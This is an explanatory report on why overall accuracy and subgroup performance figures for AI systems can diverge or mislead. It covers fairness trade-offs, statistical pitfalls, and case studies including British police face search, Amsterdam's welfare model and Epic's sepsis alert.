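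This can happen, and the program that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need did have a misleading label. But biased labels can't explain every loss of accuracy. Group DRO lowered overall accuracy on Waterbirds, where the correct label doesn't depend on the background. A developer who blames the labels needs independent evidence of the truth, such as a later test result, because otherwise any drop in accuracy could be excused this way.

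Cofone also argues that fairness can't conflict with accuracy when the definition of fairness is about accuracy, as with equal error rates. This argument is weaker, because two groups can have error rates that are equal but high.

### Levelling down

Suppose a tool detects 90% of ill patients in one group and 70% in another. A developer whose only task is to close the gap can raise the threshold for the first group until the tool detects 70% of its ill patients too. The first group then gets fewer false alarms, but the tool misses three times as many of its ill patients, and the second group gains nothing. Most participants in the child welfare study objected to this approach, which is called levelling down.

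A target based on the worst-off group doesn't encourage developers to lower performance for a better-served group. In this example, changing the first group's threshold leaves the lowest sensitivity at 70%, so a developer trying to raise that figure has no reason to make that change. Group DRO follows the same principle, since making a better-served group worse does not reduce the highest group error.

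Methods that favour small groups can harm others. When Sagawa and colleagues set the adjustment for small groups too high, those groups improved but larger ones got worse. They also tried a simpler remedy, showing the model equal numbers of examples from every group. This worked well on both image tasks, but on MultiNLI it lowered overall accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. A developer who reports only the accuracy gap before and after applying a remedy can hide these losses, so buyers should ask for each group's accuracy before and after.

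### Whether the gains last

Group DRO protects against changes in how common each known group is, as when a hospital with few elderly patients merges with one that has many. It offers less protection when the people within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of bird species within the minority group in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods, though the paper's own method held up better. A medical tool could have the same problem if its developer equalised sensitivity for a minority using data from mostly young members, and a hospital then used it on older members.

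A new hospital may also differ in ways unrelated to its patients. The tissue slides came from hospitals with different staining and imaging procedures, and Miller and colleagues think these differences caused most of the shift. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to make a model less sensitive to such differences, greatly reduced the spread in accuracy at the new hospital but didn't eliminate it. A hospital buying a tool that performed evenly across groups elsewhere would therefore have to repeat the subgroup test on its own slides.

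## When subgroup figures mislead: causal and statistical analyses

Suppose a hospital tests a tool on its own patients and finds it 91% accurate for one group and 77% accurate for another. The vendor may have neglected the second group, but a gap this large can also appear when the tool is as accurate as any tool could be for both groups. Chance, patients missing from the data and the choice of measure can also create gaps or hide them. Most critics of simply reporting accuracy by group want more careful comparisons, not a return to the overall figure.

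### When the best possible model has a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study the best possible predictor, which gives each person the true probability of the outcome given the available information. They show that even this model usually performs unequally across groups whose data differ, so more training data wouldn't close the gap.

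They use causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. One of the simplest graphs describes what they call covariate shift. Imagine a model that predicts a disease from people's exposure to a toxin:

1. An arrow runs from exposure to disease, because the toxin causes the disease.
2. A two-headed arrow joins exposure and group. Some unmeasured factor, such as where people live, makes exposure more common in one group.
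3. Nothing else joins group and disease, so two people with the same exposure have the same risk, whichever group they belong to.

| Exposure | Chance of disease | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% | 40% | 95% |
| Medium | 40% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

If the model flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, it flags only people with high exposure. Its accuracy is 91% for group 1 and 77% for group 2, because half of group 2 has medium exposure, where the outcome is hard to predict. Its sensitivity is 53% for group 1 and 29% for group 2. Yet its probabilities are correct for everyone, and adding group membership as an input wouldn't improve them.

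Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to check whether exposure explains a gap like this. The evaluator reweights the whole test population so that its mix of exposures matches group 2's. Each person's weight is the probability that someone with the same exposure belongs to group 2. If the groups are equally large, the weights are 1/3 for low exposure, 5/6 for medium and 1/2 for high. The reweighted population has an accuracy of 77%, the same as group 2, so exposure explains the whole gap. If the two figures had differed, the difference would need another explanation.

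The right variable to control for depends on the causal graph. In the label shift graph, the disease causes the signs that the model uses, as an infection causes a fever. The disease is more common in one group, but ill people have the same signs in both. A model that ignores group membership then has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups. Its accuracy can still differ between them, and the evaluator should control for who is ill. However, the best possible model also uses group membership, which carries information about the base rate, and its error rates therefore generally differ between groups.

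Evaluators seldom know the causal graph behind real data, but the comparison can still help. Pfohl and colleagues trained models on Californian census records and compared results across racial and ethnic groups. Differences in inputs such as education and occupation explained more of the gaps between groups when the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 than when they predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs lacked some relevant information.

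A controlled comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose the developer had little data on people with medium exposure, and the model guesses at random for them. The model performs worst on Group 2, but it performs just as badly on the reweighted population, so the comparison shows no unexplained gap. The method also fails when the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, as when an AI system can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. The weights are then close to one for members of the group and close to zero for everyone else, so the evaluator is comparing the group with itself.

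Even a gap that exposure fully explains may be worth closing, for example by developing a further test for people with medium exposure. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup results, and choosing the controls based on knowledge of how the data arose.

### Patients missing from the data

The toxin example assumes that the test data represent the population. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of being included in the data, but ill people had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. A similar gap could arise if one group had more trouble seeing a doctor.

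Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. The data will contain about 100 ill and 640 healthy people from the first group, and 50 ill and 640 healthy people from the second. The disease will seem to affect 14% of the first group and 7% of the second, although the true figure is 20% for both. A model that fits these data perfectly will underestimate risk in both groups, especially the second. Testing it on more records from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the same kinds of people are missing from those too.

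Some missing data are less harmful. If people's chance of entering the data depends only on their group or on other inputs to the model, the best model's probabilities remain correct for everyone. If that chance depends only on whether they are ill, a model that uses group membership will be wrong to the same extent in every group. An evaluator can't tell which of these happened from the records alone, and has to find out how the hospital collected them. Wrong labels cause similar problems, as when a program used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need.

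### A higher AUC for Black patients

*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) investigates a higher performance figure for a minority, where people usually expect bias to produce a lower one. Their model predicts which surgery patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after leaving hospital. In data from the University of Michigan, where fewer than 5% of the patients were Black, its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients.

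A second model, for patients who had not recently used opioids, had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.59. That gap is larger, but there were fewer patients, so it could be due to chance.

The researchers then matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients who were similar in age, pain, other illnesses and the models' other inputs. The first model's AUC for the matched White patients was 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patients' characteristics explain much of the gap. For this model, matching removed roughly 30% to 45% of it. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the matched groups were much smaller, which makes any difference harder to detect.

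This is probably because risk varied more among the Black patients. It is easier to rank two people correctly if one is at very high risk and the other at very low risk. If everyone in a group had exactly a 20% risk, no model could achieve an AUC above 0.5 for that group.

A higher AUC therefore didn't mean that the model or the hospital served Black patients better. Of the Black patients, 26% developed persistent opioid use, compared with 20% of the White patients. The Black patients also reported more pain and lived in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods. A patient would be better off in a group with uniformly low risk, even though the model's AUC for that group would be lower. The model also gave Black patients more false alarms at a fixed threshold. The outcome may mean different things for the two groups, since it counts only filled prescriptions, and earlier research found that Black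 patients had less access to opioids.

The study comes from one academic medical centre, and matching can't rule out causes that nobody measured. Matching also doesn't always shrink a gap, and it made no difference in an earlier comparison of how well models predict kidney injury in men and women. Ladhania and colleagues recommend publishing a matched analysis whenever AUC is compared across groups.

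AUC can also miss a gap that matters to patients. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents free software for analysing subgroup results and tries it on a chest X-ray model. The model had similar AUCs for different racial groups, but its specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly. A false positive on that label means the model called an X-ray clear when it showed an abnormality. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using the same threshold for every group produced different error rates.

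Accuracy was the misleading measure in their other test, on a model that identifies malignant skin lesions. It differed significantly between groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others, while AUC did not differ significantly.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Some gaps between groups are unavoidable because fairness measures conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) prove versions of the same result. If base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a system calibrated for every group can't also have equal sensitivity and false positive rates across groups.

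Suppose a tool gives every patient a risk score of either 10% or 60% and flags those who score 60%. The tool is calibrated, so 10% of the patients with the low score are ill, as are 60% of those with the high score.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Scored 60% (flagged) | 800 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 480 | 120 |
| Scored 10% (not flagged) | 200 | 800 |
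| Ill but not flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, a 60% chance of illness. But the tool misses far more of the ill patients in group 2 and wrongly alarms far more of the healthy patients in group 1. Chouldechova's formula shows why:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

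The base-rate term is 1 for group 1 and 0.25 for group 2. If precision and sensitivity were equal in the two groups, group 1's false positive rate would have to be four times group 2's.

This helps to explain the dispute over the COMPAS risk tool. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, while its maker replied that a high score had about the same precision for both groups. Both claims could be true. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Long notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between races. A calibrated tool would therefore tend to have a higher false positive rate for men, and it isn't obvious that this would be unfair to them.

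The theorem rules out perfect equality on every measure, but small differences may be acceptable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting measures at once. This is harder when base rates are far apart. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximate equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

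*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) suggests requiring the scores to be calibrated, and requiring equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. The fairness criteria still conflict, because a flag no longer has the same precision in each group. Equalizing error rates may have other drawbacks too. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% makes the false positive rates equal, at about 27%, but only by giving more false alarms to healthy people in the second group.

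The same work suggests choosing the measure by what the system is for. In a screening test that leads only to a second look, missed cases may matter most, so sensitivity should be equal across groups. When a court decides whom to detain, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. A doctor who applies a single threshold to a risk score needs the score to be calibrated. But an evaluator can't prove a model fair by adding more measures. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), groups can match on every measure in any finite checklist and still differ in ways it leaves out.

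### Small groups and many comparisons

If a tool finds 45 of the 50 ill patients in a subgroup, its sensitivity in that subgroup is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. The tool could be excellent for these patients or miss one ill patient in five. If it finds 450 of 500, the interval narrows to between 87% and 92%.

If a subgroup has 50 patients and only 10% of them are ill, the tool's sensitivity for that subgroup is estimated from just five people. Even if the tool finds all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 57%.

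Walston and colleagues estimated how many patients a study of tuberculosis software would need to measure sensitivity separately for men and women. They assumed a sensitivity of 90% and aimed for a margin of error of five percentage points either way. That requires 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis, so the study would have to enroll about 1,399 patients of each sex if 10% have the disease. One study with this prevalence had 1,232 patients in total. At a prevalence of 50%, 280 patients per sex would be enough, but at 0.2%, researchers would need more than 85,000.

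These estimates are rough and may be too low for comparing the sexes. If each sensitivity has a margin of error of five points, the difference between them has a margin of about seven, so the study could easily miss a five-point gap.

A buyer shouldn't dismiss a gap just because the group is small, since small samples can still reveal very large gaps. The imaginary hospital tool detected 28 of 40 ill majority patients and 2 of 10 ill minority patients. The confidence intervals for these detection rates are about 55% to 82% and 6% to 51%, so they don't overlap even though the minority figure is based on ten people.

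Testing many subgroups can also produce false findings. Six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 36 combinations. Suppose a tool works equally well for all of them, and an evaluator tests each one with a 5% risk of a false finding. If the tests are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one subgroup will seem to differ significantly.

meval deals with this using the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With 36 tests, the strongest result has to pass a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014. The next has to pass 0.05 ÷ 35, and so on until one fails. This protects against false findings but makes moderate gaps in small groups even harder to confirm.

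The number of tests also depends on which groups the evaluator compares. Comparing every pair among 36 subgroups would take 630 tests, so meval compares each subgroup only with people who differ from it on every trait. For women under 25, these are men aged 25 and over. This requires fewer tests, but a difference could be due to sex alone or age alone, and the evaluator would need a further comparison to find out.

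Evaluators can also mislead themselves by picking the worst subgroup from the results and then testing it as if they had chosen it in advance. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, offer a way to search for subgroups that avoids this mistake. Their program repeatedly splits the test population in two where performance differs most. Because the search tends to pick groups that look unusual partly by luck, they recommend measuring performance for the chosen groups on separate data. That requires more patients, which is a problem for small groups.

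### Borrowing data from other groups

An evaluator with ten patients from a subgroup can report the model's average performance on those ten, which is unreliable, or use its average for all patients, which assumes the model performs equally well on the subgroup. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) combines the two averages and gives a group's own results more weight when it has more data.

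As a simplified example, suppose overall accuracy is 90% and subgroups' true accuracies typically differ from it by about five points. If a subgroup of 1,000 people has a measured accuracy of 70%, the combined estimate is about 71%. For a subgroup of ten people with the same measured accuracy, the estimate is about 86%, because a result that low could easily occur by chance in such a small group.

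SureMap also estimates a group's results using data from related groups. Its estimate for older women draws on results for other women and other older people, while allowing for an effect specific to older women. It uses a statistical formula to set the weight of each effect from the data. Clients that use the same AI system can improve one another's estimates by sharing averages and group sizes, without sharing individual records.

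Khodak and colleagues tested this by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing the estimates with results from the full data. In one test, they treated each of 50 American states and territories as a separate client evaluating a model that predicted income. When SureMap used data from the other clients, its typical error was about half that of the simple subgroup averages, and it did better for 48 of the 50. In a speech-recognition test, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding data from even one other client improved the estimates.

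However, pulling small groups towards the average makes their gaps look smaller. If the system really was only 70% accurate for the subgroup of ten, an estimate of 86% would hide most of the problem. Khodak and colleagues warn that this can lead to overconfidence about fairness and say that evaluators must also look at the confidence intervals. Publishing the raw counts would also help readers see how much of an estimate comes from the group itself.

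### Missing labels and the choice of groups

None of these methods works unless evaluators know who belongs to each group. Walston and colleagues don't think demanding more data from patients is realistic, because patients have a right to keep such information private. They suggest that researchers who lack demographic data also test the product on a public dataset that has it. A large gap there could point to a weakness in the product's training. But the patients in a public dataset may differ from the hospital's own, and the vendor may already have trained the product on it.

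Other information can be missing more often for some groups. In the Michigan data, a questionnaire score for physical health was missing for 20% of Black patients and 14% of White patients. The researchers filled in such gaps with estimates, so the models used estimated values more often for Black patients.

Evaluators also have to decide how finely to divide people. For their census experiments, Pfohl and colleagues combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders into a group called "Other", which had 8,910 people in the income data, compared with 412,572 in the White group. "Other" was also the group for which the income model gave noticeably inaccurate probabilities when it didn't use race and ethnicity. The published result doesn't show which of these populations the model served badly, or whether it served them all badly.

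Subgroup analyses can leave out small groups altogether. meval lets users set a minimum group size, which prevents meaningless results but may exclude the people about whom the least is known. Evaluators can at least list the groups that were too small to assess, so that readers don't take their absence to mean that no problem was found.

Testing traits one at a time requires fewer people but can hide problems in combinations of traits. In the census data, the effects of single traits accounted for most of SureMap's improvement. But in face classification, Microsoft's 2017 program misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, compared with the 7.7% expected if the effects of skin tone and sex had simply added up. Evaluators should therefore test at least the combinations they have reason to worry about, and choose them before seeing the results.

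### Fair statistics and fair outcomes

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects more broadly that even perfectly measured subgroup figures describe only an algorithm, while people experience the decisions of a whole organisation. Narayanan thinks the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes".

Hiring software is one of Narayanan's main examples. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether they can predict job performance. A program that scored applicants at random could have equal error rates for every group and still be useless for choosing employees. In one video-interview tool, digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to the same video greatly changed the candidate's score.

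Equal error rates also do not resolve more basic problems. Even if COMPAS had treated Black and white defendants identically, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit, and defendants might have no effective way to challenge a wrong score. Narayanan argues that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from such problems, partly because companies find group differences easier to fix.

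This is a strong argument against treating a bias audit as proof that a system is fair or useful, but a weaker one against measuring subgroup performance. A test of overall performance would expose the random hiring program, which is a good reason to require both overall and subgroup figures. Narayanan still considers differences in error rates meaningful warning signs, but objects to treating fairness measures as targets that an algorithm must satisfy.

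Narayanan's example from Kentucky shows that the effects of using an algorithm can differ from what its own statistics suggest. After the state introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. A table of the algorithm's error rates by race couldn't have revealed this pattern, which researchers found by breaking down the judges' decisions by race and county.

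## Systems in use: cases where overall and subgroup figures pointed to different decisions

A few organisations have had both overall and subgroup figures for a system and had to decide what to do with the system. The best-documented case is a face-search tool used by British police. Such cases usually become public because something went wrong and a journalist, researcher or regulator looked into it. The cases below therefore help explain how people weigh the two kinds of figure, but they can't show how often subgroup results change a decision.

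### The British police face search

The Police National Database lets police forces across the United Kingdom share intelligence. Officers can search it with a photograph of an unknown person, such as one from a security camera or a phone. The software compares the photograph with about 19 million custody photographs and lists the people who look most similar. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing in England and Wales, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software that forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

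The software, made by Cognitec, was upgraded in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches as before. The same tests found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, then ran a much more detailed test, described in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

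In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. The hit rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned anyone.

Without a threshold, the software listed the most similar faces and put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. But in this mode it also lists strangers whenever the person isn't in the database. The table gives the results at five thresholds, with false positive rates for each group.

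| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

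Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the hit rate by less than one point, but it raises the false positive rate for Black women from 10% to 72%. Someone who knew only that the hit rate was at least 99% couldn't tell the two settings apart. Breaking the results down by race but not by sex would also have hidden how much better the software did on Black men than on Black women.

At a threshold of 0.80, false positives were about 100 times as common for Asian volunteers as for White ones. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 100, because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as the rate itself. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio between Black and White women from roughly 100 to about 5, but widens the gap between their rates from 10 percentage points to 57.

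Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test but created a difference in hit rates between groups, with 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs, since it kept the hit rate above 97% with very few false positives.

A false positive usually harms a stranger in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search photograph. That stranger tends to be of the same ethnic group and sex as the person police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would be wrongly listed as the top match if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest.

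| Threshold of 0.70 | Share of arrests | Share of wrong first candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |

With this mix of searches, the overall false positive rate was 13%, compared with 34% when every group was equally common. The software was no more accurate for any group. The overall rate was lower because police would search less often for the groups with the highest error rates. A force that measured only the overall rate in its own searches would therefore see a smaller problem than the laboratory did.

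### More leads or fewer false matches

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

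The council's documents acknowledge that the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. They also describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and quote forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting meant that about 10,500 fewer searches produced a lead. Some of the lost leads must have been useful. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven true matches in every 100, but the volunteers' faces were large and in focus. Blurred images from security cameras probably produce lower scores even for true matches, so a strict threshold could lose many more of them.

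The share of searches that return a possible match is a poor measure of success because it includes wrong matches. At a threshold of 0.70, the software returned a candidate in a third of the searches where any candidate would have been wrong. A force that counted only leads would have preferred that setting to all the stricter ones. To weigh the decision properly, the chiefs would have needed to know how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, and which groups the wrong ones affected. They could have estimated both by rerunning searches from solved cases at each threshold.

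In this case, the chiefs had the subgroup results and acted on them, but then decided that the overall loss of leads mattered more.

The government gave the public a more selective account when it released the results in December 2025. The Home Office said that when the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. It added that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups, but it left the error rates for each group out of its summary and only linked to the full test that contained them.

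The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. If the 99% comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where false positive rates for Black women were at least 10%.

The Home Office's main defence is that the software doesn't decide anything. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before acting. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. The council's documents stated that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match.

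This defence is reasonable if the checks work, but the laboratory did not test them. An inspection of police forces published in November 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they do. Inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. Police also didn't always record their searches, which makes it harder to find out how often a wrong match led to a suspect.

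Pete Fussey, who reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, objected that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, concluded that police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, hadn't known about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarity. Earlier in 2025, before the results were public, the police inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition searches and to search every available image before closing an investigation, according to Biometric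 Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought new software from Idemia, the French company whose algorithm had very similar false match rates across groups in NIST's tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same volunteers. Idemia's scores use a different scale, and at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 the software found the right person every time and returned no false positives for any group.

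The gaps reappeared outside that range. At a looser threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a very strict threshold of 7727, the hit rate was 90% for Black women and 96% for White men. Whether the new software treats groups equally therefore depends on the threshold, which someone has to choose and enforce.

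The software could also make errors in use despite a perfect score on 401 volunteers. The test included 60 Black women, and software that makes no false matches for them could still do so for up to about 5% of Black women in general.

The real database is also more than 100 times larger than the one in the test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a separate study of a live camera system, assumes that a low false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of photographs searched. On that assumption, the old software's rate of 0.04% for White people would become about 4% in a search of the whole police database. A threshold that produced no errors in the test might produce some in use, and poor images could make true matches score too low. Forces might then ask for a looser threshold again.

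Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised the same concern in *Facial Recognition Technology*, a March 2026 letter to the Home Secretary. A minister had told the committee that the new software could be used at settings without statistically significant bias. The committee asked whether police had to use those settings, whether they were still using the old software outside a pilot, and how many people they had arrested after a mistaken match. It cited allegations of wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, one of them made after the laboratory's results came out.

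The old software seems to have remained in use well after its bias became public, since inspectors still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp reports that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Some of those searches may have been of other databases, but 74% is much closer to the rate before the threshold was raised than to the 14% afterwards.

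The government announced new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog on November 4, 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A watchdog with access to subgroup results could at least ask about them before police choose a threshold.

Another British force, Essex Police, did pause its live face recognition, which scans people passing a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Whether a live system is judged fair can also depend on its threshold. The National Physical Laboratory judged Corsight's software fair at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 when the software searched a list of 18,000 people. The verdict at 55 partly reflects a lack of data, because only three volunteers set off a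 false alert at that threshold, too few to show whether the false alert rate differed between groups.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or mistakes, and it made fairness to subgroups a central aim from the start. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, covers the project from design to cancellation.

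In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers changed the weights of the training examples, and this gap largely disappeared. In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

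The live applicants may have differed from the people whose past investigations the developers used for training. Chance may also explain part of the reversal, since only some of the 1,600 were flagged. Either way, equal error rates in a test didn't guarantee equal error rates in use. Training experiments would suggest the same result when the people within a group change.

The city measured subgroup performance twice and changed its plans both times, so it clearly didn't rely on overall accuracy alone. But its decision to stop was easier than the one the British police faced. Smart Check's results were disappointing overall as well as unequal across groups, so the city didn't have to give up a useful tool to avoid the bias. Some representatives of welfare recipients had opposed the project from the outset because it placed applicants under suspicion, an objection that better error rates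 wouldn't have answered.

### A health programme that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. American hospitals used its scores to decide which patients with complex illnesses to offer extra help, such as more contact with nurses. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for this help and referred others with fairly high scores to their doctors.

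The researchers compared about 6,000 Black patients with 43,500 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the program predicted costs well for both groups. But Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

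The researchers found the gap only when they compared scores with patients' health. If the hospital had selected patients so that Black and White patients had equal needs at the cut-off, the percentage of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 18% to 47%.

The researchers also trained three new models, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, but 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of cost and health. In a national dataset, that version reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

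The outcome that the manufacturer and its customers chose to predict probably kept them from seeing the racial gap in health. It isn't clear that anyone knew about the gap and considered it less important than accuracy. Asking for subgroup figures would have helped only if somebody had also asked what the program was meant to predict.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that warned hospitals when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

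At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it.

Part of the difference may come from which predictions are counted. A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model did much better when the researchers counted warnings given after patients had met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only warnings given before a doctor ordered a blood test for infection, it did little better than chance. The model may have been detecting signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would raise its AUC without giving anyone an earlier warning.

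When Epic overhauled the model in 2022, it changed the definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and began recommending training the model on each hospital's own patients, according to the health news site STAT. The Michigan results therefore don't apply to the later version, but a hospital still needs a local test, because a model trained on one hospital's data may perform differently from the same product elsewhere.

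The overall figure's failure here was apparent without any breakdown by race or sex. An AUC measured at one set of hospitals did not reliably predict performance at another, and each hospital's patients are a subgroup of those the product serves. The Michigan findings don't show that Epic's figure led hospitals to skip demographic tests.

### Advertised accuracy and advertised fairness

Under American consumer-protection law, an unsupported performance figure can count as deceiving buyers. The FTC's allegations about Workado's claim that its detector was "98 percent" accurate concerned kinds of writing, not groups of writers. A correct overall figure for the text customers were submitting would have exposed the problem, but it wouldn't have shown whether the detector wrongly flagged non-native speakers' writing more often.

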